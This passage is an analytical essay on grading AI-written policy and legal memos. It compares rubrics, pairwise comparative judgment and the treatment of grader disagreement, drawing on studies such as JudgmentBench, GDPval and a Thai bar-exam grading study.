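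The rule for combining criteria can also change which of two models ranks higher, even when every judgment about their answers stays the same. Drozdov and colleagues give each criterion one to three points, but count an answer as correct only if it meets all the criteria and its sources check out. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points and got 42.9% of the questions fully right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro earned more points than GLM-5.1 (80.9% against 76.8%) but had fewer fully correct answers (23.2% against 27.6%, a gap that could be due to chance).

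Good answers that the rubric's author did not foresee are a harder problem. In German exams, graders must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong because it differs from the model solution. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Korrekturleitfaden*, a guide for law exam graders, warns against sticking rigidly to the model solution and suggests asking the exam's author about alternatives that many students chose. Nagl's solution is to give points for the argument rather than the conclusion.

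This works unless the conclusion changes what the rest of the text should cover. Suppose a rubric gives four points for analyzing whether the state may require audits, and six for how an agency would enforce them. A writer who argues convincingly that the state has no such power has little reason to discuss enforcement. The memo can't get more than four points if it is graded out of ten, but grading it out of four would allow full marks for less than half the work. Nagl, who makes the point with an abstract example, thinks the examiner has to choose a rule for such cases because the choice can't be made by formula.

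One mistake often causes others. If a memo wrongly concludes that a bill is safe from federal law, its advice to leave the bill's wording alone will be wrong too. German examiners are not allowed to penalize the same error twice, so they judge later steps against the candidate's own earlier conclusion and penalize only new mistakes.

Some mistakes, such as relying on a court decision that does not exist, should outweigh everything else. Examiners disagree about which errors are serious enough to fail an otherwise decent script. Nagl therefore recommends listing these errors in advance, with a deduction or a cap on the grade.

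Some qualities belong to the whole text, such as a sense of what matters most. Strecker and colleagues want points for method, such as the choice and ordering of arguments, and discuss whether to award them separately or within each part. Nagl objects to letting graders award points on general impression, because this brings back the private standards the rubric was supposed to replace. But Nagl would accept a small pool of such points, perhaps a tenth of the total, if graders have to give a written reason for using it.

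### A rubric for part of the audit memo

The following example applies these choices to the part of the audit memo about federal law. Suppose no federal statute mentions audits of AI models, but a federal agency tests the same models under another law, and state audits would delay its work. A court could strike down the state's bill for obstructing the federal program, even though no statute forbids it. The memo contains this paragraph:

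> Federal law poses no serious threat to the bill. No federal statute forbids states from requiring audits of AI models, and a court will not strike down a state law merely because Congress might act later. Developers will argue that a different audit in every state would burden a national market, but that is a complaint for Congress, not a court. The committee therefore does not need to change the bill's wording to fit federal rules.

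A short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the paragraph meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the question of whether federal law overrides the bill | 1 | Yes |
| Checks whether a federal statute expressly forbids such state rules | 2 | Yes |
| Checks whether the bill would obstruct a federal program | 3 | No |
| Gives the strongest argument against its own conclusion | 2 | Disputed |
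| Gives advice on the bill's wording that follows from its own conclusion | 2 | Yes |

Under the rules that accompany the table, a memo can earn full points whatever it concludes about federal law. Graders judge its advice on wording against the memo's own conclusion. If the memo relies on a statute or decision that does not exist or is no longer valid, it gets at most three points for this part.

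The paragraph loses three points for overlooking the federal testing program. It keeps the two points for its advice, which is wrong only because the earlier conclusion is wrong. Without the rule on repeated errors, graders might disagree about whether to deduct for the advice.

Graders still disagree on the fourth criterion. One could award two points because the paragraph presents the developers' best argument. Another could award none because the federal program is a stronger argument, and the paragraph gets even the weaker one wrong, since courts do hear complaints that a state law burdens trade between states. The first grader's total is seven and the second's is five, so if the pass mark is six, they disagree about whether the paragraph passes.

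The rubric's author could fix this by replacing the criterion with "Says that developers could challenge the bill in court as a burden on trade between states." The paragraph clearly fails that, so both graders would give five points. But a memo with a better objection that the author hadn't thought of would get no points for it. The new wording produces agreement because the author, instead of the graders, decides which objection counts, and does so before seeing any memo. That is worthwhile when the main objections are well known, but on a new kind of AI law, the best memos could lose the most points.

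### Objections

Coarse scales make agreement look higher partly because they discard information. Suppose one grader gives three memos 9, 7 and 5 out of ten, and another gives them 5, 7 and 9. The graders rank the memos in opposite orders, but if they only had to say whether each memo deserves at least 5, they would agree on all three.

A total built from many yes/no criteria can take many values, as supporters can point out, but it still omits whatever the graders ignored within each criterion. A brilliant analysis of the federal testing program and an adequate one would both get three points. This matters more as models improve, because once most memos meet most criteria, their totals cluster near the maximum. Nagl thinks the scale should depend on what the criterion tests. For the memo, that could mean yes or no for whether it mentions the federal program and several levels for how well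 it analyzes the conflict, though this would reduce agreement somewhat.

A bad rubric can also mislead competent people. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, had two experienced annotators choose the better of two AI answers for 100 general tasks, such as coding and everyday questions. Their choices matched the established preference 92% of the time when they used rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time when they used rubrics written by Gemini. Random guessing would match 50% of the time. The annotators never worked without a rubric, so it is unclear whether Gemini's rubrics were worse than having none. The tasks were also deliberately hard, since many of the worse answers were longer, better formatted or more confident.

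In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks what 120,000 will come to in savings over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a figure scores higher than one that asks. A policy rubric that gives points for "a percentage chance that the courts will uphold the bill" could cause the same problem. A memo that makes up a figure of 73% would score higher than one that explains why there is no good basis for a precise estimate.

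Zhang and colleagues have evidence that people can write better rubrics. In their project, two annotators each wrote criteria from the question alone, and a senior reviewer kept the ones they agreed on. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75% of the time when it graded with just two of these criteria, compared with 58% when it used a full set it wrote itself. With eight human criteria, it chose correctly 85% of the time.

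For policy memos, though, it is less obvious who can judge which rubric is better. An industry lawyer and a safety researcher might each write a careful rubric for the audit memo but weight the burden on developers very differently. Graders using the same rubric could agree almost perfectly with each other and still disagree with a panel using the other one. Nagl recommends measuring how much grades change between versions of a rubric as well as between graders. None of the studies above appears to have tried this with rubrics written independently by two experts, so their figures may overstate how well a second team would reproduce the grades.

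An exam in Poland shows how much official grading criteria can leave unwritten. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three AI models take the qualifying exam for the chamber that hears disputes over public contracts. For the written part, the models had to analyze a case and draft a judgment. The official committee failed all three, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An AI grader that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points, according to Nagl.

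Nagl's explanation is that the committee failed the judgments for fundamental errors. A rule capping the grade for such errors might have brought the scores closer, but nobody has tested that. There were also only three judgments, and the model grader may have applied the criteria badly. Karp and colleagues hoped to learn how far a model grader was from a human committee, and a stronger model might do better today.

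Still, the committee most likely knew things about what makes a judgment unacceptable that were not in its criteria. An experienced Polish lawyer might have applied that unwritten standard without being told. A panel on AI regulation can't count on this, because the field is too new for its members to have learned the same unwritten rules. Its rubric has to spell out more of the standard than the Polish committee's criteria did, and some of it may be hard to put into words. In JudgmentBench, for instance, attorneys who compared answers in pairs ranked them almost perfectly in the intended order of quality, while attorneys who scored them with rubrics barely managed to.

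## The case for comparing two answers instead of scoring one

In comparative judgment, a grader reads two texts and chooses the better one, and a statistical model turns many of these choices into a ranking. Its supporters think people are bad at placing a single text on a scale, even with a rubric. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one. An expert who can't say whether the audit memo deserves a 6 or an 8 may easily see that it is better than another memo on the same bill.

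Choosing also removes differences in strictness, since a strict grader and a lenient one can still choose the same memo.

Another argument for comparison is that some expert knowledge is tacit. Experienced lawyers may recognize good strategic judgment when they read it, yet be unable to list its elements in advance. A rubric limits graders to the criteria its author listed, while a comparison lets them use everything they know. But it also lets them use the private standards that rubrics are meant to replace.

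### From choices to a ranking

The usual way to turn choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each text a strength, θ, and assumes that the probability of a grader choosing text A over text B is

exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B)).

A computer then finds the strengths that make the graders' actual choices most likely. Suppose 30 graders compare each pair of three memos:

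| Pair | Choices for the first memo | Choices for the second memo |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 10 |
| B and C | 20 | 10 |
| A and C | 24 | 6 |

The strengths that fit these choices are 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C. Only the differences between strengths matter, so researchers usually make the strengths add up to zero. The model fits this example perfectly and would have predicted the last row from the first two. Graders therefore don't need to compare every pair, which helps when there are twenty memos and 190 possible pairs.

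The model assumes that quality has a single dimension. Suppose instead that C had beaten A by 20 to 10, while the other two results stayed the same. A would then beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, and the model would give all three memos a strength of zero, as if the graders had been unable to tell them apart. This could happen if one memo had the best legal analysis, another the best plan for enforcement and the third the best political forecast, and the graders ranked those qualities differently.

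### A direct test with 51 lawyers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons against rubrics with a single group of experts. Its 30 tasks came from a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey, and included drafting replies to the arguments in an opponent's brief. Some tasks involved regulation, such as how a federal anti-kickback law might apply to a client's patient program. But all the tasks were work for commercial clients, and none involved policy memos or constitutional law.

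Such work has no answer key, so Yang and colleagues created differences in quality by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including completeness, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 answers per level for each task, so different lawyers usually saw different texts.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received three answers, one from each level, without the labels, and either scored each answer with the task's rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers switched methods after every task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

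| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | .908 | .150 |
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Tasks with "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Tasks with "excellent" ranked above "good" | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tasks with "good" ranked above "intermediate" | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

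The rankings from the rubric scores were not clearly better than coin flips, which would put the better level first in about 15 of the 30 tasks.

### How weak choices produce a strong ranking

Lawyers who were wrong a third of the time produced a nearly perfect ranking because Yang and colleagues pooled about 17 lawyers' choices for each task. If 17 judges decide independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The actual rankings put the better level first in 82 of 90 cases, or 91%.

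Panels that grade policy memos are usually much smaller than the one in JudgmentBench. With equally accurate judges, a panel of three would have a correct majority 74% of the time, a panel of five 79%, and a panel of nine 86%. A developer who hires three experts shouldn't expect as good a ranking.

Averaging rubric scores also reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove errors that graders share, including any built into the rubric. Pooled comparisons have the same weakness when most graders share a preference unrelated to quality.

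The lawyers' pooled choices also ranked the three levels, not individual texts. They therefore give more support for using comparisons to judge which of two AI models writes better memos than for using them to judge which of two particular memos is better.

### Did the lawyers agree with each other?

The lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues in only 66.2% of comparisons. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels for the same task made the same choice 55.3% of the time. This is very close to the 55.7% expected if each lawyer independently chose the better level 66.9% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²).

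These figures probably understate how well the lawyers would agree about the same pair of texts, because the lawyers usually read different texts. Only three comparisons involved a pair that more than one lawyer had judged. For rubrics there were 206 such overlaps, and reliability was .442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate. JudgmentBench therefore can't show whether comparisons make lawyers more consistent with each other, only that comparisons came closer to the order the researchers intended.

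### How much of the advantage was length?

Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, and a program that always chose the longer text would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons.

To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again after reversing the difference in length. For example, if an excellent answer had 1,500 words and the intermediate one had 800, the researchers had Claude write a new intermediate answer of about 2,200 words. The share of these pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

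Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

- before the reversal: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
- after the reversal: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%.

This gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about 66% of the advantage above chance was associated with length. The estimate is rough, and the share not associated with length could be from 6% to 57%. Under the model, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent text about 57% of the time if the texts had been equally long. A majority of 17 such judges would then be right about 72% of the time, instead of 93%.

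Some of the preference for length may have been reasonable, since Claude may have added useful analysis when it wrote the longer intermediate answers. But the size of the gap in length hardly mattered: the lawyers matched the intended order in 64.0% of the comparisons with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest. If they had been rewarding the extra analysis, they should have matched it more often as the gap grew. It seems more likely that many of them noticed which text was longer and took that as a sign of quality.

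Speed may have made this worse. Half the comparisons took less than two minutes, although the lawyers could spend up to 20. In a quarter of the pairs, one text was at least 962 words longer than the other, and the extra words alone take about four minutes to read. Each text appeared in two comparisons, which saved some reading, but many lawyers must have skimmed. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order more often in the slower half of the evaluations (70.8%) than in the faster half (64.9%).

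Length can distort scores too, as it may have done when the law professors graded essays in 1968. But comparing two texts side by side may make the effect easier to notice. The simplest remedy is to give every writer the same word limit, which would be easy for a policy memo because committee chairs often set one anyway.

The link with length also makes the model graders' results hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues tested eight models, and all of them matched the intended order more often with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it in 89.0% of comparisons, far more than the lawyers did. It may be a better judge of legal work, or it may prefer long answers more consistently.

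### Were the rubrics a fair opponent?

The rubrics came with Harvey's tasks and were not designed to separate these three levels. One had only two criteria, while the longest had 26. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better answer won only slightly more often than it lost. For example, excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of single-criterion comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

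Yang and colleagues checked 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% dealt with one of the six qualities they had varied, mostly completeness. If the answers differed mainly in nuance or judgment, these rubrics would have missed much of the difference. A better rubric might have done much better, so the study is strong evidence against these rubrics but weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

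The intended order is also an imperfect standard, because telling a model to write an "intermediate" answer doesn't guarantee that it will be worse than a "good" one. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences were realistic, but the only numerical check was a set of paired comparisons by GPT-5.4. It picked excellent answers over good ones 69 times out of 100, and good ones over intermediate ones 67 times. The researchers therefore used comparison to help validate the same standard they then used to test comparison.

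The most experienced lawyers were the least likely to match the intended order. Those with at least 20 years' experience matched it in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with seven years or less matched it in about 74%. This weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, since the most experienced lawyers should have the most of it. Perhaps they were less careful, or saw that some of the "excellent" answers were merely longer. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, so the gap could also be partly chance.

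### Comparisons that take an hour

OpenAI uses comparisons on a larger scale to test whether AI models can do professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers and compliance officers, and 220 of the tasks are public. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and supplied their own work as a standard. Other experts in the same occupation then compared that work with a model's, without being told which was which, and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so the experts read far more carefully than graders did for most texts in JudgmentBench.

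After an hour of careful reading, two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time, with a tie counting as half an agreement with either choice. Chance agreement on this measure is at least 50%, so the figure corresponds to a kappa-like score of at most .42, which is not high. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to the human's, they thought the model's work was better in 23% of cases.

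Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa or alpha, which they considered less directly applicable because their scores have an order (loss, tie, win). But weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle ordered scores, and correcting for chance matters here because GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders choosing at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. This high chance agreement may partly explain why graders agreed most about the weakest models, although Patwardhan and colleagues point out that those models' work was also easier to tell from a professional's.

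The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time and with a model grader 66% of the time. Both figures measure agreement with individual people, so the model grader was somewhat worse at matching an expert's judgment than another expert would have been. The grader was based on GPT-5 and agreed less with people about the work of strong OpenAI models, possibly because it favored writing like its own.

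None of these figures is specific to law or policy. Patwardhan and colleagues report agreement by model, not by occupation. With only five public tasks per occupation, a separate figure for lawyers would be very uncertain.

Presentation may also have influenced the experts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of comparisons when the work was a PDF but only 14% when it was plain text. The tasks differed between formats, so the gap can't be attributed to layout alone. Still, Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, and a well-designed PDF could also help a policy memo.

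Newer models match or beat the professionals in most comparisons. In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. In a 2026 update by Patwardhan and colleagues, the top model reached about 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Once most models beat the professional, comparing them with each other is more informative. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, using OpenAI's 220 public tasks. It converts blind comparisons into Elo ratings, a scale from chess that works much like Bradley–Terry strengths. A gap of 120 points means that the higher-rated model wins about two comparisons out of three. But the judges are no longer human experts, so the ratings add no evidence on how well experts agree. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a page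 about the test, a rotating panel of three AI models replaced a single AI judge in June 2026.

### No reasons and no pass mark

A preference alone gives no reasons, so a committee chair who learns that a memo beat 80% of the others can't check the verdict or tell the writer what to fix. GDPval required its graders to write down their reasons. When they preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed instructions. Written reasons are useful, but they may not be what decided the choice. For example, a grader who preferred a memo for its length could sincerely write that it was "more thorough".

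Comparisons also don't show whether any memo is good enough. Since Bradley–Terry strengths add up to zero, they would stay the same if every memo became worse by the same amount. One solution is to include a text of known quality, such as the professional's work in GDPval. For policy analysis, it could be a memo that experienced committee staff consider barely acceptable, and any memo that reliably beat it would pass.

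A win rate does not show how bad the losses are. A memo that loses because its summary is slightly dull counts the same as one that relies on a nonexistent court decision. Patwardhan and colleagues had to ask a separate question to measure this. Experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing work as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but worse than the human's.

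Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, combining the methods by having graders use a rubric to compare two texts. The rubric would remind graders what to check, but they would still make one overall choice instead of adding up points. GDPval's model grader works this way, and OpenAI credits the rubrics with making grading more consistent in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). But neither OpenAI's account nor the paper compares agreement with and without rubrics. A bad rubric could also mislead graders, as Gemini's rubrics misled people who used them to compare answers in RubricBench.

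Another way to combine the two methods is to use each for the part of the job it suits. In AA-Briefcase, another test of professional work, Artificial Analysis uses pass/fail checks to judge whether a model followed instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. It uses comparisons to judge the quality of the analysis and, separately, the presentation. For the audit memo, graders could first check that the cited cases exist and that the memo considers the federal testing program, then compare only the memos that pass. Judging presentation separately might also make graders less likely to mistake a good layout for good analysis. The checks would set a minimum standard and provide some of the reasons for the result, while the comparison would let graders consider qualities that no one thought to put in the rubric. Policy experts would have to try this to find out whether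 it makes them agree more often.

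## The case for treating disagreement as information

Rubrics and comparisons both produce a single verdict from graders who disagree. Some researchers object that competent graders differ for good reasons on certain questions. If so, the disagreement is itself a finding, which is lost when a method averages the grades or trains the graders until they agree.

Suppose three constitutional lawyers grade the legal section of the audit memo. All three think its conclusion is sound, but it never mentions the leading case. Two give it 7 out of 10 because the argument is still right. The third gives it 2 because a legislator who can't cite the case can't defend the bill. The average of 5.3 suggests a mediocre memo, though none of the three thinks it is mediocre. The committee chair would learn more from hearing that the only problem is the missing case, which a staff member could add in a minute.

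The idea of treating disagreement as information comes from research on labeling texts to train AI models. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that labels from many people on the same sentence show the "range of reasonable interpretations". *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), from the same group, added that researchers usually miss this range because they either use too few people or keep only the majority's label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, made the same case for language research in general, pointing out that a text can have several plausible labels. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed work published from 2020 to 2025 and called the habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

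Aroyo and Welty also made a much stronger claim, that outside mathematics truth is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. This is hard to accept for policy analysis, where a memo that relies on an overturned precedent is wrong however many graders pass it. But the case for keeping disagreement requires only that some questions have more than one good answer, or that the grading standard leaves some questions open.

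German exam law applies a more modest version of the idea by barring examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution wrong. The rule comes from two 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court, and courts can fully review whether an examiner broke it. Nagl stresses that a defensible solution with weak arguments can still earn fewer points than a stronger one, because the rule protects only the result. Under this rule, a grader who thinks federal law overrides the audit bill could not fail a memo for arguing the opposite well, but could deduct points for arguing it badly.

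The same body of law lets each examiner set their own standards for a task, as long as they apply them equally to every script, so two examiners can legitimately give the same answer different grades. The best study of this kind of disagreement comes from a law exam in Thailand.

### Three examiners and one missing statute

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues had three examiners grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Five participants had each answered three questions on partnership and company law. The examiners did not know that one participant was an AI model. They had written the questions and model answers, and each graded alone, using the question, the model answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation. The researchers skipped the usual meeting to agree on standards because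 it would have removed the variation they wanted to study.

The regulation sets a range of points for each combination of final answer and reasoning:

| Reasoning | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | – |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | – |

Krippendorff's alpha was .78 on the first question, .55 on the third, and .75 on the two together. On the second question it was −.34, which lowered the figure for all 15 answers to .36. This figure is very uncertain because there were so few answers, and its 95% interval runs from −.09 to .71.

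The second question was about a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. According to the model answer, the company has to pay because section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects a seller who acted in good faith. Three participants reached the right conclusion but, according to the researchers, did not name this section. The regulation has no rule on how many marks to deduct for such an omission.

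| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

All three examiners accepted the final answers as right and disagreed only about the reasoning. Answers like these are contested items, which competent graders split on because the standard does not say how to grade them. Alpha was .36 overall but .73 for the 12 answers left after removing the three contested items. The panel was fairly reliable, and the low overall figure reflects a single unresolved question.

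### The models followed the majority

The researchers gave the same materials to 26 model graders and sorted them by average score on the three contested answers. Twenty-two averaged at least 5, which the researchers count as in or near the range of B and C (6 to 8). Sixteen of these were within that range, four were below it and two were above it. Three more models averaged between 4.5 and 4.8.

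No model consistently reproduced A's reading. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with an average of 2.3, but it scored the three answers 1, 0.5 and 5.5, and its scores for all 15 answers had a correlation of only .22 with A's.

A developer who chooses the model grader that best matches the panel's average will therefore probably get one that grades like B and C. Its scores would not show that a qualified examiner had failed the same answers. The three leading models studied most closely had an alpha of .77 with each other, about twice the examiners' figure. Much of that gap exists because the models shared one reading of the regulation and the examiners did not, though it could easily be mistaken for better grading.

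A's reading could be common or rare among Thai examiners. If one examiner in a random sample of three holds a view, the share of the whole profession that holds it could be anything from 1% to 91%. The models might be following a standard that nearly every examiner shares, or one that most of them reject.

### Do models split where experts split?

Panels would save money if they could find contested texts without paying several experts to read everything. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, suggest using disagreement between models to find such texts. They took yes/no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a UN speech treats climate change as a security issue. Thirteen models and three doctoral students classified 100 texts from each study.

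For two of the studies, five subject experts also classified 20 texts per study, 10 on which the models agreed most and 10 on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, which is not much better than guessing on a yes/no question. The doctoral students agreed at the same rates, so expertise did not increase agreement on the difficult texts.

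Nakamura and colleagues also found that better instructions remove some disagreement. In one task, the students' alpha rose from about .27 to .64 after the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The same three students classified the same texts both times, so practice may explain part of the gain. But most of the recent models, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed more with the students under the new instructions. This is good evidence for detailed rubrics, since many of the original disagreements apparently came only from vague rules.

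The Thai results suggest that disagreement between models is an unreliable way to find contested grades. On the three contested answers, the highest and lowest scores from the three leading models differed by 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 points. On the other 12 answers, they differed by 1 to 3 points. Sending human graders only the answers with the widest gaps would have missed all three contested answers. Classifying a short text is also simpler than grading an essay, so the 93% and 60% figures may not apply to policy memos.

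### Agreement from a shorter list

Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Models Disagree* that clearer instructions can also hide a disagreement without resolving it. They had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits, a form of government food assistance. The models were 91% to 96% accurate on whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. But when they described each comment's main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments.

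The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 categories that experts had developed for these comments. The number of different themes each model used fell from between 122 and 288, depending on the model and the wording of the instructions, to about 16. Full agreement rose to 29.9%, and the share of comments with three or four different themes fell from 78% to 12%. Najera and colleagues conclude that the list suppressed disagreement without resolving it. A shorter list raises agreement whether or not it fits the comments.

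However, many of these disagreements may have come from the instructions rather than from differences in interpretation. A convenience store worker, for example, objected that the rule would be impractical for the store and that fresh food would spoil. One model labeled the main argument as the burden on small stores, and another labeled it as wasted inventory. Both were right, but the instructions asked for only one main argument. If the models could have listed several, their labels would not have conflicted. Graders who have to give a policy memo a single score face a similar problem, and scoring its legal analysis, practicality and political forecast separately would remove some of their disagreements.

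In a smaller test with 40 comments, a human annotator chose labels independently, then saw the models' labels and could revise. The annotator changed 21 labels, and nine of the new labels expressed an idea no model had proposed in the first round. Seeing other readings apparently helped the annotator think of new ones, though the study did not measure whether the new labels were better. Because the test had only one annotator, it also can't show how often people would have disagreed.

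### Telling a defensible split from carelessness

The danger is that a panel could excuse any disagreement by calling it defensible. A tired grader who skipped two pages of the memo also disagrees with the others, but the chair learns nothing from that grade. Three kinds of evidence help distinguish defensible disagreement from careless grading, and the Thai study has two of them.

Repeat grading is the most direct way to test whether an examiner's disagreement reflects a standard or chance. Suppose examiner A gave an answer a 1, then graded it again a month later without seeing the first score. Another 1 would mean A is applying a standard, while a 6 would mean the first score was mostly chance. The study reports no repeat grading by the examiners. The researchers re-ran only the three leading models, and the models' consistency is not evidence of A's.

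The scores themselves are a partial substitute. Grader A gave 1, 1 and 2 to three answers that seem to share the same omission. A averaged 5.6 points below B and C on those three answers but only 0.7 points below them on the other 12, so general strictness can't explain the gap. A bad day while grading the second question can't easily explain it either, because A's scores for the other two answers to that question were within two points of the average of B and C.

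Written reasons can show whether graders noticed the same thing. On the first contested answer, Grader A wrote that the candidate had left out the decisive section and deserved minimal credit. Grader B wrote that the section was implicit but not named. Their disagreement is defensible because they noticed the same omission and gave it different weight.

Other comments fit this account less well. A objected that the second contested answer ignored the difference between registering and publishing the change of directors. Claude's comment credits that answer with relying on section 1023/1, but according to Gemini's comment, the answer does not name that section. Whether a text names a section is a matter of fact, so one of the models may simply have misread it. A also wrote that the first answer relied on section 1023 alone, but the only section that answer cites by number in the published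 translation is section 66.

Careless mistakes should be scattered across texts and criteria, while a difference in standards should show up wherever the disputed point arises. A's three largest gaps from the other examiners all fell on the contested answers. The chance of this would have been one in 455 if the large gaps had fallen on answers at random. That figure overstates the evidence if the researchers noticed the shared omission only after seeing the scores.

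The signs suggest that A was applying a real standard, at least to the first answer. But a grader can apply a standard consistently and still be wrong. The regulation requires examiners to score each issue in a question separately. The second question had two parts worth five points each, and section 1023/1 mattered only to the first. In commenting on the first contested answer, A didn't criticize the second part, where the conclusion was also right, yet A gave the whole answer 1 out of 10. If the second part had earned three points, A's total would have been at least 3, and the gap from the average of B and C would have been at most 4.5 points instead of 6.5.

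The regulation left room for disagreement, but probably not for this much. Repeat grading and clustering could not have revealed this, because they show only whether a grader has a standard. Someone also has to check the grader's reasons against the rules, as German courts do when a candidate claims that an examiner marked a defensible answer wrong.

### Reporting a split panel

The means for the contested Thai answers are misleading. For the first two, they fall near the border between "somewhat acceptable" and "acceptable" reasoning, a rating that no examiner gave. If half marks are enough to pass, the first two answers pass on their means and the third fails, although B and C passed all three and A failed all three. A majority vote would pass all three answers but would not record A's objection.

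A better report gives each grader's score, identifies the point on which they split and explains what depends on it. For the audit memo, it could read:

Three graders accepted the conclusion of a memo's legal section, but two gave the section 7 out of 10 and one gave it 2. The memo omits the leading case. The grader who gave the 2 would fail any memo for that omission, while the other two would deduct a point or two. The grading instructions do not cover such omissions. All three would pass the memo if it discussed the case.

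A description of the graders' disagreement takes little more space than an average score, and the panel chair can act on it. It also helps the rubric's writer see which rule is missing.

When a panel grades hundreds of memos, readers need a summary. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating a result twice, once with every ambiguous text counted as a "no" and once with every one counted as a "yes". The true figure should lie between the two, provided that the labels on the other texts are right. Suppose a panel grades 100 memos from each of two models:

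| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear passes | 62 | 66 |
| Contested | 18 | 6 |
| Clear fails | 20 | 28 |
| Pass rate if contested memos fail | 62% | 66% |
| Pass rate if contested memos pass | 80% | 72% |

If the graders disagree only about the missing case, the better model is Model 2 for readers who insist on citations and Model 1 for everyone else. If two of the three graders were lenient about the omission, a majority vote would show only that Model 1 won by eight points.

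The range becomes less useful as the number of contested memos grows. If half the memos are contested, the two pass rates are 50 points apart. But leaving out contested memos makes the range too narrow, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend counting doubtful cases as contested. A panel also shouldn't count a memo as contested merely because its scores differ, since careless grading would then widen the range too.

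Agreement figures should also show where the examiners disagreed. "Alpha was .73 on 12 answers, and the examiners split two to one on the other three" is far more informative than an alpha of .36 alone. Anyone testing a model grader against the panel should also avoid forcing contested items into one correct grade. Nagl recommends accepting a set of grades when several are defensible, and cites a study in which model graders chosen using forced single labels performed up to 31% worse.

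A panel can treat disagreement as information and still settle its differences. In an exam, candidates who make the same omission should lose the same points, so the examiners eventually have to agree on a rule. They can grade independently first, then discuss the contested answers and grade them again. Publishing both rounds would show what the panel decided and how much its members disagreed beforehand.

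A developer who needs a single number can also choose one interpretation of the standard and report the result under it. The developer should choose before the grades are collected, because in the example above the winning model depends on the interpretation.

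## Do legal and political questions divide graders differently?

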